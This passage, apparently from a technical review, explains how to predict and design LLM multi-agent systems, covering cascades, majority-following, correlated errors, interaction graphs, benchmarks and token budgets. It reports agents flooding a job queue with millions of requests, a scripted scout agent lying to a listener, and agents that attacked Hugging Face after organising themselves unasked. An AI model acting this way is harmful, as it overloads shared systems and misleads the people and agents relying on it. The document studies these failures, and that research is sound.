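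$$A(k,q) = \sum_{m=0}^{k-1}\binom{k-1}{m}q^m(1-q)^{k-1-m}F(m,k)$$

Either this agent was a seed or its other contacts led it to share, so

$$q = \rho + (1-\rho)\sum_k w_k A(k,q)$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of seeds and $w_k$ is the fraction of links that lead to an agent with $k$ contacts. To solve this, one puts $q = 0$ into the right-hand side, puts the result back in, and repeats until $q$ stops changing. A similar sum over agents then gives the final size of the cascade. The calculation assumes that the network has few short loops and that an agent's number of contacts is unrelated to its neighbours' numbers.

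For a small $\rho$, the repetition may stop at a low value of $q$. As $\rho$ increases, it can reach a tipping point where this low solution disappears and $q$ climbs to a much higher one. Even a tiny seed can set off a large cascade if each new sharer leads, on average, more than one further contact to share after seeing only that sharer. On the sparsest network, this average was 0.79 for the gun post and at most 0.33 for the others. The gun post therefore needed seeds of only about 1.6% to reach 73% of the agents, while the other three cascades grew smoothly with the number of seeds.

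On the two denser networks, all four posts had a tipping point. These are the lowest and highest fractions of seeds, across the four posts, at which a post reached half of the agents:

| Network | LLM agents | Mean-field prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Random, five contacts on average | 5.9% to 20.6% | 5.8% to 21.1% |
| Heavy-tailed | 5.6% to 14.7% | 4.4% to 13.3% |

This agreement is less remarkable than it looks because, as Baumann and Starnini point out, the agents decide independently and have no information except the post, $m$ and $k$, so $f$ describes them completely. Oddly, the police post spread slightly earlier than predicted, although the agents received exactly the prompts used in the measurement. Small errors in $f$ matter a lot near a tipping point, which may explain part of the difference.

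### Leaving out the number of contacts

Baumann and Starnini repeated the prediction with a simpler response that depends only on the fraction $m/k$, which they obtained by averaging the measured responses over the values of $k$ in the network. For the heavy-tailed network, this gave tipping points of 1% or less, compared with 4% to 13% for the full response. Agents with at least 10 contacts made up 11% of the population but supplied 94% of the weight in the average, and these agents share at lower values of $m/k$ than the rest.

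Weighting each $k$ by the number of agents with that value reduced the average error in predicted cascade size, over all posts and networks, only from 14% to 9% of the population. No general correction is available, because the error can go in either direction. For the gun post on the sparsest network, the averaged response gave a 0.45 probability of sharing when one of three contacts had shared, but the measured value was 0.82, so the prediction missed the large cascade.

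Predictions were usually worse when the response was measured in one large group and applied to every agent. If the response for $k = 155$ is taken to depend on the fraction of contacts who shared, an agent with one sharer among three contacts behaves as if 52 of 155 had shared, and the prediction is that every post spreads from the smallest seed tested. If it is taken to depend on the number of sharers instead, an agent with three contacts can never see enough of them to respond, and the predicted spread is minimal.

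The averaging error disappears when all agents have the same number of contacts. A designer who controls the interaction graph can use this to make measurement cheap. If every agent has exactly 10 contacts, there are 10 settings to measure, which takes 2,000 queries per post. If agents can have any number up to 10, there are 55 settings and 11,000 queries, still far fewer than two million. (Whether such a graph suits the agents' task is a separate question.)

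### Following the majority

Earlier experiments used groups in which every agent sees all the others. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), each agent receives a list of the others' opinions, A or B, and chooses which to support. It has no memory and no reason to prefer either. Let $x$ be the fraction of agents supporting A minus the fraction supporting B. For nearly all the models tested, the probability of choosing A was close to

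$$P(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\tanh(\beta x) + 1\bigr]$$

The majority force $\beta$ measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At $\beta = 0$, the agent chooses each of the two options with probability 0.5. At $\beta = 2$, if 60% of the group support A, it chooses A with probability 0.69.

Physicists use the same formula for magnets, so its consequences for a group of $N$ agents are well known. If $\beta$ is below 1, no lasting majority forms. If it is above about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, the group soon agrees completely. Between these values, a majority forms, but the time needed to reach complete agreement grows exponentially with $N$, so a large group practically never reaches it.

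In most of the models, $\beta$ fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues therefore estimated a critical size for each model, beyond which agreement becomes impractical. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may have different critical sizes. Since $\beta$ can change with group size, engineers should measure the response at the group size they plan to use.

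A follow-up study, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions about real issues, where agents do have preferences. It adds a bias $h$ towards one side:

$$P(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\tanh(\beta(x+h)) + 1\bigr]$$

A group can then get stuck on the option its members like less. Suppose $\beta = 2$ and an agent chooses A 70% of the time when the others are evenly split, which corresponds to $h = 0.21$. A large group that starts evenly split will come to favour A. But if nearly all the agents support B at the start, support for B settles at about 93%, which is a second stable solution of the formula. Talamali's robots behaved similarly when all of them could hear one another.

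For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the measured values of $\beta$ and $h$ allowed this for more than 60% of the opinion pairs. In one experiment, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50. The 50 switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 were removed. The formula predicted such tipping points fairly well across models and opinions.

When agents see only their neighbours, following the majority does not ensure agreement. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, also follows the majority strongly when agents must choose between two colours. On one network, however, its groups reached consensus in only 18 of 30 runs. Agents that follow the majority can get stuck when the network is divided but each agent's neighbours mostly share its colour.

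### Biases that a first answer does not reveal

Memory makes an agent's response harder to measure. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents play a naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list, gaining 100 points if the names matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt contained its last five interactions but no information that it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on a single name, within about 15 rounds for most models.

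Groups settled on some names more often than others, even when single agents had no preference. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 70B chose the letter M over Q in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction, it chose M 56.3% of the time, because it treated the two letters differently in mirror-image situations. An agent that had just failed to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, returned to M with probability 0.85. With the letters swapped, it returned to Q with probability only 0.45. M therefore came up more often, so agents that chose it matched more often, and the group tended to settle on it.

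A test of a single agent can therefore reveal the bias, but only if it includes the memories that the agent acquires in a group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured the response for every possible memory in a game with two words. They read the response probabilities from the scores that a language model computes for every possible next token, so they did not need to repeat each query many times. They then used the stored probabilities to simulate groups far larger than they could have run with real LLM agents.

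Small groups could settle on either word, depending on chance at the start. In most cases, groups above a certain size always settled on the same one. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. It resembles an emergence threshold, but it comes from simulation, not a proof. Groups did not always settle on the word that single agents preferred. For one pair of words, groups of six or more Llama agents settled on the other word.

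Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other name and measured how many it took to convert the group from its shared name. This tipping point ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and on which name the group had started with, so a figure measured for one model may be useless for another.

### How the number of measurements grows

In the two-word game, each remembered interaction has four possible outcomes, since the agent and its partner each chose one of two words. An agent that remembers up to $H$ interactions can therefore have

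$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + \dots + 4^H = \frac{4^{H+1}-1}{3}$$

different memories. At 200 queries per setting, the cost rises quickly as the input gets richer:

| Input that varies | Settings | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sharers among 10 contacts | 10 | 2,000 |
| Last 5 interactions, two words | 1,365 | 273,000 |
| Number of sharers among $k$ contacts, for every $k$ up to 155 | 12,090 | 2.4 million |
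| Last 10 interactions, two words | 1.4 million | 280 million |
| Last 5 interactions, ten words | about $10^{10}$ | about $2 \times 10^{12}$ |
| One message of 100 tokens | about $10^{470}$ | about $2 \times 10^{472}$ |

If the provider makes the model's scores available, reading them directly removes the factor of 200, but this hardly matters in the last rows. An engineer could sort free-text messages into a few categories and measure one response per category. This assumes that all messages in a category have the same effect, which would also need testing.

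Baumann and Starnini suggest refining the response step by step, first for each persona and then for each history, until the predicted group behaviour matches the simulated behaviour. This would show how much detail the prediction needs, but it requires full simulations of the group, and avoiding those is one of the main reasons to predict from a single agent.

Their results cover four posts, one small model, one prompt and a yes-or-no choice. It is unclear how well they would hold if even the wording changed. De Marzo's first study had to label the opinions "k" and "z" because agents strongly preferred "yes" to "no" whatever the others had chosen. Agents that use tools also choose among far more than two actions. Every change of model or instructions requires a new measurement.

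### Agents that make the same mistakes

Large groups are often easier to forecast because individual deviations cancel out. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) replaced LLM agents with simple formulas fitted to their answers. When all the agents react to the same population-wide figure and their remaining variation is independent, the method's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of agents. The error may stop shrinking when agents perceive the figure differently. For one decision, whether to work, the error was the same with 3,200 agents as with 100.

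Agents that run on the same model may not vary independently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents had to build a game together. All started at the same time, and 18 gave their branch (a separate working copy of the code) the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all lose if everyone does, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. When agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 per second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

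Engineers can forecast how often independent agents will make the same choice by measuring how often one agent makes it. If one agent picks a branch name with probability 0.6, about 18 of 30 agents will pick it, so the engineers would expect a clash. They would be wrong to assume that separate agents make different choices. The job queue is harder to forecast from tests of one agent, because each agent responds to congestion that only a group creates.

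Predictions go further wrong when something that the measurement left out affects all the agents at once, such as a document they all read. Suppose each of $n$ agents makes an error with probability $p$, and $c$ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. The variance of the fraction of agents that make an error is

$$p(1-p)\left[\frac{1}{n} + c\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\right]$$

With 1,000 independent agents and $p = 0.1$, the standard deviation is about 1 percentage point, so nearly every run has an error rate between 8% and 12%. With $c = 0.2$, the standard deviation is about 13 percentage points. The average error rate is still 10%, but it varies between runs as much as it would with five independent agents, and adding more agents barely reduces the variation.

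Correlation also weakens the usual safeguard of having several agents check the same work. If 11 independent reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, but this rises to 10% if the reviewers are always wrong together. The reliability formula that Bjerknes and Winfield used for robots also assumes that failures are independent.

An average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose an engineer tests ten wordings of the same situation and finds errors in 10% of the answers. Every wording may cause errors 10% of the time, or one wording may always cause them and the other nine never. If 1,000 agents receive the same wording, the first case produces about 100 errors, while the second produces either none or 1,000. The engineer can tell these cases apart by recording the responses to each wording separately, and can then simulate the group by choosing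 one wording at random for all the agents instead of a new one for each.

Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on its Claude models. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

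## Local views and interaction graphs for LLM agents

Engineers can limit what LLM agents see and which other agents they hear from. If agents exchange messages in rounds and have no other way to influence one another, limiting the links guarantees that an error can reach only agents within $r$ links of its source in $r$ rounds. This holds for any model, as it does for simpler units. Only experiments can show whether limiting views or links also makes the group's results more predictable, and how much useful work it prevents. The findings so far depend heavily on the task, and many come from models that developers have since replaced.

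### How an error travels

Engineers often connect LLM agents in one of four ways:

- In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. An early error reaches every later agent, and no agent has independent work to compare it with.
- In a star, a hub exchanges messages with all the other agents, which do not contact one another. A worker's error reaches the others only if the hub passes it on, but the hub's own errors can reach everyone at once.
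- In a tree, each agent reports to one above it. An error has to get past the head of a branch to leave that branch, but an error by the head can affect the whole branch.
- In a full mesh, every agent hears every other. An error can reach the whole group in one round, and so can a correction.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error as a kind of infection. Suppose an agent that holds the error passes it along each of its links with probability $\beta$ per round, and drops it with probability $\delta$. While few agents hold the error, it spreads faster than it disappears if

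$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where $A$ is a table with a 1 for each link and a 0 elsewhere, and $\rho(A)$ is the size of its largest eigenvalue. For ten agents with two-way links and $\delta = 0.2$, this gives:

| Graph | Links | Most rounds needed to reach everyone | $\rho(A)$ | Error grows if $\beta$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9 | 9 | 1.9 | 10% |
| Tree (one head, three deputies, two workers each) | 9 | 4 | 2.2 | 9% |
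| Star | 9 | 2 | 3 | 7% |
| Full mesh | 45 | 1 | 9 | 2% |

By this formula, the mesh is the most dangerous graph. In experiments with LLM agents, however, errors quickly spread throughout the star and built up more slowly in the mesh. This may be because the formula counts how often an agent receives the error but not how often it receives the right answer. The full model closely matched the observed growth, but the researchers fitted its parameters to each graph separately, so the match does not show that an engineer could predict the spread from the graph alone.

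### When a hub stops errors

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple account of what a hub can contribute. Suppose $n$ workers each handle a separate part of a task, each goes wrong with probability $p$ independently of the others, and a single surviving error spoils the result. If nobody checks the parts, the group fails with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

which is at most $n$ times $p$. If a hub catches each error with probability $d$, then $p(1-d)$ replaces $p$. Four workers with $p = 0.1$ fail 34% of the time without a check, and 10% of the time with a hub that catches three errors in four.

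The value of $d$ depends partly on what the hub can compare. Anthropic had a listener agent make decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. The listener relied on four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody warned the listener that a scout might lie. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while the more capable Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Giving workers strictly separate views avoids duplicated work but removes the overlap that helps the hub catch errors. A hub that runs on the same model as its workers may also miss mistakes it shares with them.

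*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) supports the point about overlap, though with the old models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. When the researchers made some agents faulty, accuracy fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy, 10.5% in a flat group and 23.7% in a chain. They attributed the hierarchy's smaller drop to its top agent, which saw several versions of the same answer.

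The graph also affects how a group tends to fail. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, analysed 851 records of LLM groups at work. Groups arranged in successive layers tended to lose information between stages, and groups with a hub tended to fail at checking the result. Where all the agents wrote to a shared pool of messages, later readers gradually reinterpreted the task. In additional data, groups of peers tended to wait for one another or confuse their roles. The records came from several software frameworks, which could have caused the differences, so Liu and colleagues also ran all four designs in one framework and found broadly the same patterns. Information about the graph raised a small model's score at diagnosing failures from 0.17 to 0.35 out of 1, but a stronger model's score rose only from 0.37 to 0.40.

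### Predicting from the graph alone

In May 2026, Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, proposed a way to compare graphs before running any agents. They scale each row of the link table to add up to 1, which gives a table $P$, and compute

$$M = (I-\gamma P)^{-1} = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2P^2 + \dots$$

with $\gamma = 0.9$. Each entry of $M$ adds up one agent's influence on another over routes of every length, and each extra link reduces the weight by 10%. They then calculate three numbers:

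- The spectral radius is the size of the largest eigenvalue of $M$, and should predict drift, meaning how much error accumulates.
- The spectral gap is the difference in size between the two largest eigenvalues, and should predict how fast the agents reach consensus. (The second eigenvalue plays a similar part when robots average their readings.)
- The condition number is the most that $M$ can stretch any list of inputs, divided by the least. It should predict fragility, meaning how far a disturbance changes the result.

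To test these predictions, agents running Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, updated a record of three values through 12 steps. The chain used one agent per step. In the star, four agents proposed an update at each step and a judge combined them. In the mesh, four agents made proposals, criticised one another's and voted. Each graph had 100 trials:

| | Chain | Star | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius | 1 | 10 | 10 |
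| Measured drift | 2,094 | 1,184 | 1,241 |
| Spectral gap | 0 | 9.00 | 9.23 |
| Measured change in disagreement (lower means faster consensus) | 0.27 | −3.44 | −1.66 |
| Condition number | 9.95 | 28.61 | 13.00 |
| Measured effect of a disturbance | 238 | 444 | 247 |

The drift results were the opposite of the prediction. The chain has the smallest spectral radius because influence runs one way and stops at the last agent. But each agent adds its own error, and no agent averages these errors out. If a group averages $k$ independent proposals at each step, its error should shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so the chain should drift twice as much as the groups of four, and it drifted 1.7 to 1.8 times as much.

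Parks and Alharthi therefore multiply the spectral radius by an averaging factor, which is 1 for the chain and about 0.5 for the others. They report that this gives the observed order, but by their own figures it doesn't, since $10 \times 0.5$ is still more than 1. The chain comes last only if the averaging factor is used alone. The extra agents also add model calls. If each agent writes once per pass, a trial takes 12 calls in the chain, 60 in the star and 96 in the mesh.

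The consensus prediction was half right. The chain came last, as expected, but the star beat the mesh, whose results varied greatly between trials. The chain has only one agent at each step, so its "disagreement" is its distance from the correct answer.

Fragility matched the predicted order. The star was clearly the most fragile, but the chain and the mesh differed by far less than the variation between trials. The condition number also depends on group size, so a chain of 24 agents would score about 13.9, more than the mesh of four. Parks and Alharthi call their work a case study and acknowledge that three graphs provide almost no statistical evidence.

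### What "error amplification" measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports a much larger comparison, which in its 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with nine models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It compares a single agent with four kinds of group: independent agents whose answers the software simply joins, a star, a full mesh whose agents debate, and a hybrid that adds some links between the workers of a star. Every design had the same total token budget.

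The study gives an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for the mesh, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the star, where a single agent counts as 1. The researchers used the tokens in the agents' records to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, so these figures are not ratios of failure rates. Single agents failed 53% of the tasks, independent groups failed 63%, or 1.2 times as many, and the other groups failed 52% to 55%.

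Error amplification also had no significant effect of its own in the researchers' statistical analysis of success rates. They had assigned each design a single amplification value for all the benchmarks, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of the design's other features. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* compares its theorem with the figures of 17.2 and 4.4, but the groups in the main experiments had at most four agents. The theorem would limit their amplification to 4, which both figures exceed, so it must concern a different quantity.

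The rates of particular errors are easier to interpret. Independent agents left out previously established information at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 11.2% in the mesh and 8.3% in the star. Adding links between the star's workers raised the rate of coordination failures from 1.8% to 12.4%.

### Tasks that split and tasks that run in sequence

The task mattered far more than the graph. These are the success rates of single agents and the relative changes when a group took over:

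| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Star | Full mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

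Financial analysis splits into parts that agents can work on at the same time. One agent can read regulatory news while a second searches company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations, and a hub combines their findings. In PlanCraft, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A group of agents assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, but only the third agent's work was necessary.

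Because the token budget was fixed, these extra exchanges left fewer tokens for reasoning in each turn. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns of about 670 tokens, while a star averaged 27.7 turns of about 170. Single agents also already did well on PlanCraft, and groups rarely helped once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold was the study's best-supported finding. But groups did not always help when single agents scored low. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, single agents scored 34.4% and the star did 19% worse.

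The researchers' formula picked the best of the five designs for 87% of the held-out configurations. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), Google's summary of the first version, calls these "unseen tasks". But the configurations came from familiar benchmarks, and the formula predicted success rates much less accurately on a new benchmark. It can help an engineer choose a graph for a known kind of work, but not forecast how well the group will do on a new kind.

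### A view of five squares by five

*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests LLM agents under much the same limits as swarm robots. In its benchmark, SwarmBench, each agent sees a square of grid around itself, normally 5 × 5 cells, remembers its last five observations, and can broadcast a short anonymous message to nearby agents. The agents had to corner fast prey, switch an internal state in unison, carry food to a nest, flock, and push a large obstacle out of an exit.

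None of the thirteen models was best at everything, and only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 moved the irregular obstacle. Agents got stuck in traffic jams, formed clusters that shared nothing with the rest, or lost track of the nest after a few rounds without seeing it.

Widening the view from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 generally helped in four of the tasks. A 7 × 7 view added little and made pushing the obstacle slightly harder. Ruan and colleagues suspect that the longer input distracts the model from what is close by. Daymude's robots similarly gathered less well when their field of vision was too wide. A wider view also makes the agent's responses harder to measure. If each square can contain any of five things, an agent has about 390,000 possible 3 × 3 views but $6 \times 10^{16}$ possible 5 × 5 views, not counting messages and memory. Widening the view to 5 × 5 therefore generally improved performance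 in those four tasks but made it infeasible to measure the complete response function.

In several tasks, the messages an agent had received predicted its next action better than what it saw. Yet message content was only weakly related to the group's success, which depended more on how the agents moved. A designer might therefore be able to restrict messages in such tasks without much reducing the group's success, but a correlation alone cannot establish that.

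Group size had no consistent effect. Sixteen agents pushed the obstacle better than eight, but larger groups were worse at collecting food, probably because the agents got in one another's way.

### Colouring and leader election

Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, gave LLM agents classic problems from distributed computing, including colouring a network and electing a leader. Each agent had a unique name and could exchange messages only with its neighbours, in rounds. The main test used 27 networks of 4 to 16 agents, and a group passed only if every agent's final answer fitted the solution. These are some of the pass rates:

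| Model | Colouring | Leader election | Agreeing on 0 or 1 | Average of all five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 89% | 99% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 96% | 100% | 70% |
| o4-mini | 22% | 92% | 92% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 69% | 85% | 48% |

In theory, colouring takes far fewer rounds than electing a leader, but the LLM agents did worse at it. The scoring may be part of the reason, because a group passes only if every member avoids a clash. If each of 16 agents independently does so 97% of the time, the group passes only 61% of the time.

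The agents also had enough rounds to elect a leader. If every agent keeps passing on the alphabetically first name it has heard, all of them know the leader after $D$ rounds, where $D$ is the network's diameter, and they had $2D + 1$. A very short program that did this would succeed every time. The LLM agents first had to agree on a method. The transcripts show that some groups agreed too late, and that in others the agents never told their neighbours what method they were using. Agents also tended to accept what neighbours told them, including false claims about the network. Sometimes they noticed a conflict between two other agents and helped resolve it.

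Performance fell as networks grew. Grötschla and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of 20 to 100 agents, and it solved almost nothing at 100. SwarmBench and AgentsNet both date from 2025 and tested models several generations behind those of late 2026, so their scores are poor evidence of what current agents can do under the same limits.

### The cost of isolation

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test with newer models. It gave 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Isolated agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

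The connected group used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, and the isolated agents used about 310,000. But the isolated agents were told to search only the core code, and the group found about half of its flaws elsewhere. Within the core code, both found a similar number of flaws per token. The comparison therefore does not show that links made the search more efficient, because the connected agents could also choose where to look. Both searches found 12 of the same flaws, and the isolated agents found only nine that the group missed.

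Isolation does more harm when each agent holds part of the answer. Suppose four agents all know the same three advantages of option A, and each also knows a different advantage of option B. Each agent knows three advantages of A and only one of B, although together they know four of B. Anthropic divided facts this way among groups of four agents, let them talk, and measured how often a majority voted for the better option. With most models, groups did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. Mythos 5 groups reached about 85%, while a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

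These agents could all talk to one another, so missing links did not cause the problem. An interaction graph limits where information can go, but it does not make agents pass it on or believe it. Dividing facts among agents to limit their views may reduce accuracy even when every agent can talk to every other.

Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a game in 12 hours. Some groups had assigned roles, some had a "CEO" who handed out work, and some were only told to form teams. The structure made little difference, and all the games were bad. But the hierarchy was only an instruction, and every agent still had access to the same forum and code store, so the test is weak evidence about hierarchies that software enforces.

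The choice of model mattered more. Groups of 80 agents proposed 876 changes to the code when running Sonnet 4.6 and 980 when running Opus 4.6, but most never became part of the shared version. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. In effect, the agents had removed most of the links between them without being told to. Only agents running Sonnet 5 both shared files and got their changes accepted.

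### The case for self-organisation

Noam Brown, who studies multi-agent reasoning at OpenAI, thinks researchers have imposed too much structure. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, he argued in 2025 that the field's methods needed too much human guidance and would not scale. OpenAI has since trained some models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging them, and these agents form teams and divide up work without instructions. Brown said this training was very difficult because earlier models had learned to reason alone, and incoming messages disrupted their reasoning.

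Some evidence supports his view. No graph was best on all the benchmarks, so a designer has to know the task in advance to choose a fixed graph. Most of the experiments in which structure mattered used models from 2025 or earlier, which probably had little training in working together, so a fixed graph may have made up for a weakness that training can remove.

The gains from large self-organised groups are less clear. Brown gave the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit for the work of 10,000 OpenAI agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents did best within two hours, but smaller groups caught up when given more time. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that $n$ agents running GPT-5.6 Sol speed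 up work by a factor of $n^{0.5}$ to $n^{0.7}$, which makes 100 agents 10 to 25 times as fast as one. However, Understanding AI also describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams beat single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time.

Brown's argument is about how much agents achieve, and it doesn't solve the problem of predicting them. If agents choose their own links, an error can travel along any link the software permits. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also organised themselves into teams without being asked. A designer could let agents organise themselves within a permitted graph, but would then have to plan for every link in it, including those the agents rarely use.

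Software can also add links only when a task needs them. In *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026), a program groups agents by task and estimates whether their plans will meet the task's requirements, such as two agents lifting an object at the same moment. If the estimate is too low, the program opens a temporary channel and tells the agents which requirement is at risk. It then waits before opening another channel for the same task. This improved results in two simulated environments but required more messages and more decisions. The designer knows what opens a channel but not how many agents it will include, because the agents in it can call in others.

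## Message budgets and fixed message formats for LLM agents

An interaction graph determines only which LLM agents can write to one another. A designer can limit how much they write with a message budget and what the messages contain with a fixed format. Budgets mostly control cost, while fixed formats let the designer list what an agent might receive.

### How much a message can carry

A message chosen from $n$ possibilities carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a message of 50 tokens can therefore carry up to

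$$50 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 830 \text{ bits}$$

A label chosen from a list of 16 carries 4 bits. An engineer can measure how an agent responds to each label by sending each one 200 times, for a total of 3,200 queries. There are $10^{250}$ possible messages of 50 tokens, which is too many to test. Most are gibberish, but about $10^{60}$ sensible messages remain if 50 tokens are roughly 200 letters and ordinary English carries about one bit per letter, as Claude Shannon estimated in 1951.

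A token budget can't make an agent's inputs few enough to list unless it allows almost no text. A cap of 25 tokens leaves $10^{125}$ possible messages, and even a cap of two tokens leaves 10 billion.

Even with fixed labels, there are about $10^{12}$ possible sequences of ten labels, so the designer also has to restrict which label may follow which. Tasks usually need some data besides the label, and each extra field increases the number of possible messages. A price between 1 and 100 adds less than 7 bits. A 50-token free-text field for "reasons" adds another 830 bits, and the agent that reads it can react to anything in it.

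### A token budget for reaching agreement

Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI*, try to guarantee that a group of LLM agents agrees before its tokens run out. They use the same averaging model as for robots and sensors, but each of the $N$ agents holds a list of numbers, $x_i$, that describes its position. The group's disagreement is

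$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the lists. A round on a given graph multiplies $D$ by at most a fixed factor $\lambda$ and costs a fixed number of tokens, $c$. The software around the agents chooses between two graphs. While $D$ is above a threshold $\eta$, it uses a full mesh, which reduces disagreement quickly (factor $\lambda_1$) but costs more ($c_1$). Below the threshold, it uses a ring, which is slower ($\lambda_2$) and cheaper ($c_2$). The agents have agreed once $D$ is no larger than a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

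If the group starts at disagreement $D_0$, the mesh needs at most $K_1$ rounds to reach the threshold and the ring needs at most $K_2$ more to reach the tolerance. These are the smallest whole numbers for which

$$D_0\,\lambda_1^{K_1} \le \eta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta\,\lambda_2^{K_2} \le \varepsilon$$

A group that starts with at least

$$B^* = K_1c_1 + K_2c_2$$

tokens is certain to agree before it runs out.

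In their simulation, five agents start with $D_0 = 0.30$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$. A mesh round multiplies disagreement by 0.25 and uses 600 tokens, while a ring round multiplies it by at most 0.724 and uses 100. The group should therefore need one mesh round and at most four ring rounds, for a total of at most 1,000 tokens. In the simulation, it needed three rounds and 800 tokens. The mesh alone took two rounds and 1,200 tokens, and the ring alone took six rounds and 600 tokens. By these figures, switching is a compromise that takes more rounds than the mesh and more tokens than the ring, although Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas write that it "dominates" both.

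The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- All agents take part in every round, and messages arrive without delay.
- The software chooses the graph, and the agents cannot change it.
- Every agent averages with weights that keep the group's overall average unchanged.
- Every round on either graph reduces disagreement by at least the stated factor.
- The cost of a round is constant, and the designer knows it in advance, along with both factors.

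Even when all of these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only agreement and the amount of communication. The group ends up at the average of its starting positions, whether or not that is a good answer. If two agents propose opposite database designs, the average may be a design that neither would defend.

### What happened with real agents

Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas then replaced the simulated agents with language models. Five agents, including a planner, a security reviewer and a cost optimiser, had to agree on the architecture of an emergency medical app. Each one gave its position on six design questions as numbers between 0 and 1, with a written justification. The budget was 100,000 tokens, $\eta$ was 0.2 and $\varepsilon$ was 0.05. These are the results of one run for each combination:

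| Model | Switching | Mesh only | Ring only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 9 rounds, 41,727 tokens | 12 rounds, 67,593 tokens | 17 rounds, 60,858 tokens |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 rounds, 92,129 tokens | 9 rounds, 94,984 tokens | 18 rounds, 88,141 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 rounds, 84,944 tokens | 9 rounds, 108,227 tokens, no agreement | 13 rounds, 81,364 tokens |

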